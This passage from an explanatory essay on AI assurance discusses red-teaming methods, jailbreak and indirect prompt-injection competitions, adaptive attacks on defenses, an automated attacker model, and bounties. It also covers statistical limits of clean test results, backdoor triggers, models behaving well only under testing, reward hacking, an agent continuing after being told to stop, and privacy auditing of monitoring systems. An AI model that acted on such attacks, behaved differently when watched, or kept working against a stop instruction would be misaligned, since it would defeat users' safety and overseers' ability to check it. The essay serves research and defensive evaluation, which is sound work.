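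A year later, three of the 2024 critics, Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari, helped write the main proposal for fixing AI red teaming. Sinha and colleagues want it to return to security practice, with a specific adversary, written rules of engagement and an established route for reporting flaws. They compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional ones. None of the AI papers described a planning stage agreed with the host, and none of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component. Real attackers will use whichever part of a product is weakest, whether or not it is an AI component.

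Opponents reply that AI differs enough from other software to need its own reporting centers and bounty programs, and that imposing the wrong structure now could slow the field down. Majumdar and colleagues object instead that security engineers had already narrowed red teaming by making it strictly adversarial. They describe a red team that starts work before the product is built and asks what the organization did, or failed to do, that could make the product fail in real use.

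Sinha and colleagues advise teams to consult psychologists about harm to users' mental health, but their method still begins with an attacker. Because Majumdar's question does not begin with one, it could lead a team directly to the flattering chatbot. The question is much vaguer, though, and it is harder to tell when a team has finished answering it.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) points out that red teaming works best when everybody can agree that the team has found a flaw. A chatbot that reveals somebody's credit card number clearly has a flaw, but people can disagree about most harmful text.

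*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 did not define harm. Only five developed their own definition. Most of the rest took one from earlier work or left it to their automated judge. Wan and colleagues then gave eight such judges the same replies from two small language models attacked by the same method. The lead author read the replies by hand and counted 4.2% of the attacks on one model and 5.0% on the other as successes. One automated judge rated the first model more than twice as vulnerable as the second (4.4% against 1.9%). Another rated them the reverse (3.5% against 7.7%), partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

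The human labels came from one person and aren't definitive either. But a buyer who read only one of those two results could pick the wrong model, and success rates from studies that used different judges aren't comparable.

### Competitions and automated attackers

Public competitions avoid some of this trouble by fixing the rules in advance and paying for results. In 2025 the company Gray Swan ran a large competition on AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and databases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how contestants tried to make agents break stated policies, for instance by getting a medical assistant to open another patient's records. They made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. Even at that low rate, contestants made nearly every agent break most of its policies within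 10 to 100 tries.

Such contests have since become routine. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of a later Gray Swan competition between the end of 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan built the competition with British and American government institutes and with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Contestants attempt indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent leak data, destroy files or send money. This is much closer to the old meaning of red teaming than the DEF CON event was, because the adversary has a defined kind of access and the result of a successful attack, such as a missing file, is easy to recognize.

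Defenses that did well in their developers' tests have done badly against attackers who study them first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had usually tested with fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Defenses for image classifiers had also done badly against such attacks years earlier, which led researchers to write a guide to testing them.

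OpenAI has tried to help defenders by automating red teaming. In July 2026, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described a model trained to attack other models while those models were trained to resist it. Under its threat model, the attacker may change a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, and can query its target a limited number of times. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks these rules, because the attacking model could otherwise earn its reward by altering things that no real adversary could reach, which is a form of reward hacking.

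GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. In scenarios from the late-2025 competition, it succeeded more often than the human contestants. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which the company calls its most robust model yet against prompt injection, though Wallace and colleagues add that robustness is "far from solved". Using every successful attack to train the defending model is a good answer to the charge that red teaming is theater. But GPT-Red covers only prompt injections and violations of content policy.

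Outside testers report that the best safeguards now take much more work to defeat but still fail. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which keep working throughout a long harmful project. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he said that his team had found them in every frontier model it tested, though finding them took increasing effort. He attributes the improvement to the labs' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

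Some developers have invested very little in safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A jailbreak already published for the previous version worked unchanged.

FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind that test, tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks them by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Cost in money is a better measure than success rate because it accounts for attackers who keep trying, and a lab can compare it with the budget in its threat model. In the report's subtitle, FAR.AI describes frontier AI as "only as safe as its weakest model"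 because, as in an attack tree, an attacker who can choose among the four models will use the cheapest to break.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a lab runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures. If the model fails on a share $p$ of occasions, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The usual 95% limit is the largest $p$ for which that chance is still at least 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n} \ge 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

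For 1,000 tests the limit is about 0.3%. That sounds small, but popular chatbots get a great deal of use:

$$0.003 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 30{,}000 \text{ failures in ten million uses}$$

The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show whether it is. To lower the limit to 100 failures in ten million uses, the lab would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and neither is likely. Ganguli's crowdworkers, for example, used templates, which can produce tests that are not independent. If the 1,000 tests are 20 variations on each of 50 ideas, and the variations succeed or fail together, then $n$ is 50 and the limit rises to about 5.8%, or 580,000 failures in ten million uses.

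The bound doesn't hold against an adaptive attacker. The 0.3% figure describes how often a randomly chosen input causes trouble, but adaptive attackers see how the model responded, change the attack and try again. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacking model succeeded more often when it could learn from each attempt before making the next than when its attempts were independent. The gap grew with the number of queries.

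The bound also fails if testing never triggers the behavior. A model might misbehave only under a condition that occurs in 1% of real conversations and in none of the tests. The lab could then run a million tests without seeing a failure, but the model would still fail 100,000 times in ten million conversations, more than three times the supposed limit. Spelda and Stritecky mention two such cases, in which someone has poisoned the model to respond to a hidden trigger, or the model behaves well only during testing. Researchers have since used red-team methods on models with hidden goals.

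The condition may also be ordinary, such as the length of a conversation. Testers tend to ask one question and move on, whereas a patient may talk to a chatbot every evening for a month. If flattery builds up over long conversations, a test made of short ones will miss it, even if nobody tried to hide it.

### Bounties, disclosure and safe harbor

A lab can get more varied testing through a bug bounty, in which it pays outsiders to find flaws. The lab publishes what they may attack, what counts as success and how much it will pay. Anthropic ran a well-documented bounty on its classifiers, which are filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. It trained them on examples that a language model generated from written rules. Spelda and Stritecky accept Anthropic's paper on them, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), as some evidence that filters make jailbreaking harder.

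Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get a model guarded by filters to answer all ten questions on a forbidden list. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the filters also blocked too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

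The second result shouldn't have surprised anyone who had worked out what the first one proved. By the same rule of three, no successes in 3,000 hours leaves room for as many as one per 1,000 hours:

$$\frac{3}{3{,}000 \text{ hours}} \times 3{,}700 \text{ hours} = 3.7 \text{ successes}$$

This is only a rough guide, since the filters, testers and rules had all changed. The size of the prize also matters. If somebody had won the $15,000, the testers would have earned an average of about $5 an hour, and someone who badly wanted a weapon might work much harder than they did. Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 in May 2025. Reflection's report describes a later three-week bounty on prompt injection, sponsored jointly by several frontier labs, that tested agents in the software customers use.

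In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the two agree on a deadline, the maker prepares a fix, and the finder then publishes. Often a neutral coordinator warns other companies whose products may have the same flaw. The deadline stops a company from burying the report. A researcher's freedom to publish also depends on their employer, as Carlini's dispute with DeepMind showed.

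AI developers don't yet do this reliably. Sinha and colleagues describe a method for extracting training data from ChatGPT. OpenAI patched the flaw after researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. The old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek's new model is a worse example, because the flaw was already public and the developer was the same.

Jailbreaking usually breaks a company's terms of use, so outside researchers who do it may lose their accounts or receive a letter from a lawyer. A bounty removes this risk only for the people it covers and the flaws it lists. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a general safe harbor, in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Spelda and Stritecky support the idea because it would allow a wider range of people to test. According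 to Sinha and colleagues, leading companies' policies in 2025 often still didn't give good-faith researchers this protection.

The drawback of a safe harbor is that the lab has to distinguish researchers from attackers posing as researchers. Conventional security handles this with rules of engagement, which protect testers who stay in scope, take no more data than they need and report promptly. This approach carries over fairly well to jailbreaks. It is less useful for studying how a chatbot treats lonely people over several months, because the difficulty there is getting access to the conversations, not the threat of a lawsuit.

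### Reporting a disposition

These practices all developed around software flaws. The finder can demonstrate such a flaw with one example, and an engineer can find the faulty lines and usually remove the flaw with a small change. One flattering reply, however, is little evidence that a model tends to flatter, since any model will produce one occasionally. If the model does have that tendency, there is no faulty line to correct and usually no small change that removes it.

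Security engineers have some experience with flaws they can't remove. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors that has no general fix. Manufacturers block the known attacks and make new ones harder. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording such problems in AI as classes, with each specific attack as an entry under its class. "Agrees with a user's false belief about their health" could be a class, and the heart patient's case would be one entry in it.

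The second DEF CON challenge, in 2024, tried a form of report that suits dispositions better. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) explains that contestants practiced reporting flaws in one model, rather than hunting as before for single prompts that embarrassed many chatbots. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, whose author won the prize for the best single submission, they looked for flaws that the model card had missed. A model card is the developer's published description of what a model does and how well, so it gives testers claims they can try to disprove.

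Testers can report a model's disposition as a rate and check it against the developer's claim, but only if the developer has published a figure. Suppose a developer states in a model card that the model endorses dangerous medical decisions at most 2% of the time. A tester has 200 realistic conversations with the model and sees 16 endorsements, or 8%. If the claim were right, the tester would expect at most about four, and the chance of seeing 16 or more would be less than one in 100,000. The 200 transcripts together show that the claim is wrong, though no single one would, and the developer can rerun the conversations to check. Testers can't do this with a statement such as "the model aims to be helpful and honest", because it gives no rate to compare with their results.

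Red teaming also requires someone to decide which model tendencies count as flaws. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* who gets to define problematic behavior and whose interests the testing protects. The answer is obvious for a stolen password but not for flattery, because many users like flattery and the company earns money from users who come back.

Developers have acted on at least one report of this sort. FAR.AI built a test of how readily models try to persuade people of harmful things, and disclosed the results. According to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, OpenAI and Google then made fixes that improved GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The willingness to persuade is a disposition that models show without being tricked, so it seems such dispositions can be reported and repaired, at least in part. FAR.AI adds that many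 of the problems it finds still have no technical solution.

Checking a fix to a model's behavior is harder than checking a software patch. An engineer who corrects a faulty line of code can rerun the example that exposed it. A lab that retrains a model against flattery changes billions of weights, and the new model may be blunt about heart medicine but still flatter people about their investments, or it may contradict patients who are right. The lab needs to test the model on conversations that weren't in the training data, with enough of them to measure how often it flatters people and some in which agreeing is correct.

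Someone also has to report the problem. A bounty hunter who gets past a filter knows it at once and has a financial reason to report it. But a patient who sincerely asks a model whether they can stop taking their tablets, and gets a pleasant but wrong answer, has no reason to think that anything went wrong.

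## Formal definitions of privacy

A red-team test that finds no problems can't prove that a system is safe. Differential privacy, a definition developed by privacy researchers, allows proof for one kind of harm, and its guarantee holds against any adversary, including those nobody has thought of. Google has trained a language model that meets this definition. If alignment had an equally exact definition, developers could prove that a model was aligned, or outsiders could prove that it wasn't.

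### Why removing names was not enough

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees, with names removed but each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code left in. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter roll for Cambridge, which listed the same three facts beside each name, and used it to find the governor's records. Netflix made a similar mistake in 2006, when it published about 100 million film ratings without subscribers' names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that anyone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their rough dates could nearly always find the right record, even if two of the eight were wrong.

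An organization that removes names is guessing what other information an adversary might have, and the guess gets worse as more data becomes public. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues avoided the guess in 2006 with a definition now known as differential privacy. It compares what a computation would produce with and without one person's record. If every result is almost equally likely either way, the results reveal very little that depends on that record, whatever else the adversary knows. In symbols:

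$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

$M$ is the computation, which must include some randomness. $D$ and $D'$ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and $S$ is any set of possible results. Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits the effect of one record, so that changing it can't make any result more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit. It should be far below one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a computation that published one randomly chosen record in full could satisfy the definition. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy.

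### A survey with coins

The simplest example is older than the definition. In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed randomized response as a way to ask people embarrassing questions. Suppose researchers want to know how many patients skip their heart medicine. Each patient secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the patient flips again and says yes for heads or no for tails. Patients therefore report the true answer with probability 3/4:

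$$\frac{\Pr[\text{says yes} \mid \text{truth is yes}]}{\Pr[\text{says yes} \mid \text{truth is no}]} = \frac{3/4}{1/4} = 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1, \;\; \delta = 0$$

Suppose a nosy neighbor thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient skips the tablets, and then sees the patient's answer, which is yes:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 75\%$$

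The answer can't raise the neighbor's suspicion above 75%, no matter how clever the neighbor is. An initial suspicion of 1% would rise only to about 3%.

The researchers can still estimate the true share of patients whose answer is yes. If 35% say yes, it is about $2 \times 0.35 - 0.5$, or 20%. But they need almost six times as many patients to match the precision of an ordinary survey. The protection also weakens if they ask the same patient again with new coins. Two yeses raise the neighbor's original 50% to 90%, because the epsilons add up. Engineers therefore set a privacy budget, a limit on the total epsilon they will allow.

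Differential privacy doesn't prevent people from learning about groups. If a survey shows that most patients over 80 skip their tablets, an insurer may draw conclusions about someone that age who never took part. The definition allows this because the insurer would have concluded the same thing whether or not that person took part.

### Training a model privately

Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients. The gradient for one example gives the direction and size of the change that would most quickly improve the model's prediction on it. An unusual example, such as a page with somebody's phone number, can have a large gradient and leave a recognizable trace in the weights. Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google published the standard remedy in 2016, which changes each step of training:

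1. Draw a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient for each.
2. Clip the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a limit $C$, so that no example can push the weights too far.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise in proportion to $C$, and use the average to update the weights.
4. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop before it exceeds the budget.

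For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, the update uses

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is bell-curve noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength.

Google used this method from the very beginning of training for VaultGemma, an open-weight model with a billion weights. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. Each batch had about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The batches have to be this large because every weight receives its own noise. With $\sigma$ at 0.614, the noise across a billion weights has a total length of about

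$$0.614 \times \sqrt{10^9} \times C \approx 19{,}000\,C$$

A thousand clipped gradients can add up to at most $1{,}000\,C$, so the noise would obscure them. The gradients from half a million examples can easily exceed the noise if they all point in the same direction. The model therefore learns patterns that many examples share and very little that appears in only one.

VaultGemma's guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, an adversary who thought there was a 50% chance that a certain sequence was in the training data could become at most about 88% sure. That is a worst case, and real attacks are usually much less successful. But the guarantee applies to individual sequences rather than to people, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each repeat separately. If somebody's address appears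 in seven sequences, the combined $\varepsilon$ is 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of more than a million, so the formal guarantee gives that person hardly any protection.

Privacy also made the model considerably less capable:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 (2019, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
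| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The loss in usefulness is greatest on trivia, where the answer may appear on only a few pages of the training data.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models make more false statements, where one might expect them only to know fewer rare facts. They had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims passed this check, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though Wikipedia's articles on these topics are newer than its training data.

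Ramesh and colleagues think the noise flattens a model's predictions, moving probability from the right word to wrong ones. They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without private training, it could learn a fact that appeared once in each pass through the data. With $\varepsilon$ at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times, and at 13 or below the model learned none of them. These thresholds come from an artificial dataset and don't carry over directly, since VaultGemma can answer some trivia questions with an $\varepsilon$ of 2. But a hospital that privately trained a chatbot on its patients' notes would have reason to worry that protecting their secrets made the chatbot's advice to them worse.

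### Canaries, membership tests and model reports

Labs train most models without differential privacy, so they need other ways to find leaks. Carlini and colleagues introduced one in 2019 by planting canaries, random strings such as "my number is 281265017", in the training data. Afterwards, they ranked every possible string by how likely the trained model was to produce it. The canary's exposure is

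$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible strings. With a billion nine-digit numbers, a canary that ranks first has an exposure of about 30, which means that the model has memorized it. If the model had learned nothing about it, the canary would typically rank near the middle and have an exposure of about 1.

Membership inference is a weaker attack, which only tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The simplest version checks whether the model predicts the record suspiciously well. Differential privacy limits every attack of this kind, however ingenious:

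$$\text{share of members caught} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false alarm rate} + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 2, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members of the training data can correctly identify at most 7.4% of members. If an auditor planted enough canaries in the training data and identified 20% of them at the same false positive rate, the guarantee would be false, most likely because of a bug in the code. An auditor can therefore disprove the guarantee without understanding the model's weights.

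Tests for memorization appear in the labs' reports partly because some of the researchers who invented them worked there. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues, including OpenAI's Herbert-Voss, extracted hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, some with people's names and contact details. Google's 2023 report on PaLM 2 used canaries, and its later reports on Gemini and Gemma gave memorization rates. For VaultGemma, Google followed the procedure from its Gemma 3 report. Researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with at most 10% of them changed. They found no memorization in VaultGemma and some in every ordinary Gemma model, though newer models memorized less.

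Even if a test finds zero matches in a million, the true rate could be as high as about three in a million, by the same arithmetic as for red-team tests. VaultGemma's mathematical guarantee also covers the passages that nobody tested. For an ordinary model, the test is the only evidence, and it detects only near-copies that follow an exact prompt. OpenAI is advertising for a privacy engineer to measure membership inference, memorization and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). The advertisement mentions "balancing utility with provable guarantees", but it doesn't show that any OpenAI model has such a guarantee.

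### Watching for misuse without reading conversations

Users also reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, but a lab can't rely on differential privacy to protect them while it searches for people making weapons or malware. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm for 90% of weapon makers and 0.1% of everybody else. One person's conversations then make an alarm 900 times as likely, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 900$, or about 6.8. If the lab insisted on an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and the same rate of false alarms, its monitor could catch only

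$$e^{1} \times 0.1\% \approx 0.27\% \text{ of weapon makers}$$

A monitor has to respond strongly to a person's data to catch that person, but differential privacy forbids such a strong response. Labs therefore need separate systems to study users in general and to find individual offenders.

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study users as a group. A small model reads each conversation and notes its main features, leaving out personal details. The system groups similar notes into clusters and drops clusters with too few conversations or users. A larger model describes each cluster, and another model checks the descriptions for anything that could identify someone. Staff see only the descriptions and the counts. Anthropic also runs a separate version for safety work, in which a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts.

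Insights relies on layers of filtering rather than a mathematical guarantee. *Clio* (2024) acknowledged that personal details might get through several layers, especially if those layers failed together.

In 2026, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation nonprofit METR design studies on about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw the clusters but never the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out the project's privacy threat model. The adversary is a competent outsider with public information and the best available AI models, who wants to link a person, small group or organization to something private. Specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of credits to try this. They couldn't identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.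 Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in a cluster.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that the audit assumed too weak an adversary. They planted conversations in their own copy of the system to make it reveal facts about a particular user, targeting only synthetic medical chats. Knowing only the user's age, sex and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. The automated privacy check missed serious leaks.

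Anthropic had considered planted conversations but thought them impractical. An attacker wouldn't know which weeks a study would cover, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. The target's conversation would also have to be in the sample. These are good reasons to think the real risk in the pilot was far below 65%. But they depend on how much effort an attacker will make, and Netflix could have made a similar argument in 2006. Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees instead, and mention a system called Urania that provides them.

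Anthropic Insights could help researchers find failures that no attacker caused. For example, Anthropic suggests asking whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user in each conversation. If researchers asked this about conversations on medicines, they might discover that a chatbot flatters patients, even though no patient had complained. But Claude answers the question, and nobody can read the conversations to check its answers. Anthropic warns that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. Researchers can test their questions on a public set of chats, but Anthropic found that some questions that worked well there gave misleading results with real users.

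The second system, for finding offenders, caused more trouble with business customers in 2026. Many had contracts for zero data retention, under which a lab deletes each prompt and answer as soon as it has processed the request. But a cyberattack may consist of many requests that each look innocent, so from June Anthropic kept all conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that this is still the default, with temporary exceptions for some businesses.

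In August, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how the system looks for patterns across a customer's related requests. The data stays with the customer, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI staff learn its category and severity but can't read the conversation. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires OpenAI to report. The system resembles the "strict, auditable mechanisms triggered only by harm signals" in OpenAI's earlier advertisement for a safety and privacy job. The rollout began on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

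Anthropic soon announced something similar in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer stores the data, automated systems search it for misuse, and alerts go to the customer's own reviewers. This should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's password. It seems less suitable when the customer is misusing the model, because the customer would then be reviewing alerts about its own misuse.

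The newest step is to hide the data from the lab while the model processes it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI began testing Private Inference, which keeps prompts and answers encrypted inside isolated hardware. Such hardware limits who can see the data, but not what an alert or a published statistic reveals about a person, which is what epsilon measures.

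These systems are designed mainly to find serious misuse. OpenAI also hopes to notice when an agent keeps working after its user has told it to stop, which can happen without an attacker. But a conversation in which a model agrees with a patient would be unlikely to be flagged. It would also probably happen on a consumer account, and Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

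### Trying to define alignment the same way

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee includes a number, a stated adversary and a way for outsiders to refute it. Few claims about AI safety have all three, though the standard robustness claim for image classifiers does, and FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a jailbreak come close. Differential privacy deserves only part of the credit, since security engineers have long insisted on stating the adversary. Even privacy teams at the labs often leave out the number. Anthropic describes the adversary in detail in its threat model for Insights, but gives no fixed number for how small a group of suspects counts as a breach, because that depends on how sensitive the topic is.

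A first attempt at a definition of alignment might limit how often a model gives a bad answer. Let $B(x)$ be the set of bad answers to input $x$, and $\eta$ the highest failure rate we will accept:

$$\Pr[M(x) \in B(x)] \le \eta \quad \text{for every input } x$$

$B(x)$ is hard to define because someone has to judge the answers to every possible question, and they would face the same disagreements about harm that red teams have. Differential privacy doesn't need a list of bad results because its limit applies to every set of results.

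Differential privacy avoids such judgments by comparing two cases that differ in one respect. We could do the same for flattery by changing only what the user hopes to hear:

$$\Pr[M(q,h) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(q,h') \in S]$$

Here $q$ is the question with all the medical facts, and $h$ and $h'$ are two different hopes. Suppose a model tells 5% of patients who express no preference that they can stop their tablets, but tells 15% of those who say they would like to stop. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 3$, as in the coin survey. If the developer had claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, which allows a ratio of about 1.6, a tester with enough conversations could show that the claim was false.

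This would be a useful test for sycophancy, but it doesn't define alignment. A model that told every patient to stop their tablets would get a perfect score of zero. The test would also penalize good behavior, because a good doctor speaks more gently to a frightened patient and, when two treatments work equally well, recommends the one the patient prefers.

If we required only the medical advice to stay the same and let the tone vary, we would need a similar rule for every other kind of question, specifying what should and shouldn't affect the answer. For privacy, one rule covers every dataset, which is that no single record may affect the result much. Alignment researchers have not agreed on a property to measure in the way privacy researchers measure one record's influence. They could measure a model against what its user intends, what the user would approve of after learning the facts,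 or a written specification of the kind Barak prefers. A model could satisfy any one of these and violate the others.

Privacy also cannot substitute for the missing property. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the computation must behave the same way whatever the data. A developer could achieve this with a program that ignores its training data and tells every patient that heart medicine is optional. The program would deceive everyone who asked, even though no attacker could extract a patient's record from it.

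A more realistic chatbot might be trained privately on ratings from a million people. Clipping and noise would limit each rater's influence, which would help if a few of them were saboteurs. But if 60% of raters preferred the reassuring answer, the chatbot would still learn to tell patients what they wanted to hear, even though the privacy guarantee held for every rater. Private training is meant to preserve what many records have in common.

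### What unlearning leaves behind

Machine unlearning began as a way to honor people's legal right to have their data deleted, without retraining a whole model. Researchers and policymakers later proposed using it to remove dangerous knowledge too. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) warn that this confuses removing the effect of particular training data with preventing particular outputs. Shmatikov, who had helped re-identify Netflix subscribers, co-wrote the paper with Choquette-Choo and many others.

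The surest way to remove data is to retrain the model without it, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Even then, the model may produce something very similar to what was removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs from places like Disney World. After a chatbot's developers have deleted everything about a person, the chatbot might still infer that person's illness from details in a prompt and from what it learned about similar people.

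Developers can instead train a model to avoid certain outputs, or add a filter. Bogen and colleagues note that these methods resemble alignment techniques more than unlearning, and that they make bad outputs less likely without ruling them out. They can also suppress content that nobody meant to remove. Privacy researchers who want to control what a model says therefore use the same imperfect tools as alignment researchers.

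Making a chatbot unlearn flattery would be even harder, because flattery isn't a record that a lab can find and delete. Raters may also have had good reasons to prefer many of the kind answers that taught it. Even if the lab threw out every rating that seemed to reward flattery and retrained from scratch, the model could still learn to flatter from advertisements, fan mail and customer service scripts.

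## Compliance, audits and published safety frameworks

Few safeguards come with a proof, as differential privacy does. Customers and governments mostly rely on an older form of assurance, in which a company writes down its rules, keeps records of following them and lets someone check. Banks and cloud providers have worked this way for decades, and frontier labs now do too. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to require some of these documents.

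### How an auditor checks a control

A security audit starts from a control objective, a statement of what should be true, such as that no employee acting alone can copy the model weights. The control is what the company does to make it true, such as requiring a second employee to approve every request for access. The auditor checks whether people follow the rule, usually in a sample of cases, and then gives an opinion.

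Suppose employees accessed the systems that hold the model weights 4,000 times in six months, and an auditor picks 25 of those times and looks for the approval for each. The list of 4,000 has to come from the servers' own logs. If the auditor draws the sample from the approval records instead, every access in it will have an approval, because anyone who went around the process left no record there.

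American business customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report, which follows criteria set by the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. The company describes its own system, and an outside accounting firm tests the controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls existed and were suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report covers whether they worked throughout a period, typically three to twelve months. A lab that had just introduced its two-person rule could pass a Type 1 audit, but it would need months of approvals to pass Type 2.

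ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for how a company manages information security. The company lists its risks, chooses controls, explains in writing why it left others out, and keeps reviewing the result. A certificate lasts three years, and auditors check the company yearly in between. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same method to AI, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under it. A company can hold either certificate and still judge its risks badly. It also chooses what the audit covers, so a lab could include the service its customers use and leave out the research computers that store its newest model weights.

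Sampling suits honest mistakes better than theft. If the auditor finds all 25 approvals, the 95% limit on the share of missing ones is still

$$1 - 0.05^{1/25} \approx 11\%, \quad \text{or about 450 of the 4,000 occasions}$$

and a thief needs only one. Auditors have a way around this when software enforces the rule. They try one request without a second approval, see the servers refuse it, and check that nobody changed the software during the period. One trial is enough because the program treats every such request alike. The shortcut doesn't work for a model's refusals, since a model may refuse one wording of a dangerous request and answer the next.

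### Frameworks, model reports and safety cases

A frontier safety framework has much the same form as a security audit:

| Part of the audit | Access to model weights | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Control objective | Nobody can copy the weights alone | No user gets serious help from the model |
| Control | A second employee approves each request | Refusal training, filters, checks on accounts |
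| Evidence | Server logs and approval records | Capability tests and red-team results |
| Sample | 25 of 4,000 occasions | The prompts that testers happened to try |
| Opinion | An outside accounting firm's | Usually the lab's own |

The last row shows the biggest difference. Labs hire outside testers, but a tester's report on what a model can do is not an opinion on whether the company followed its policy.

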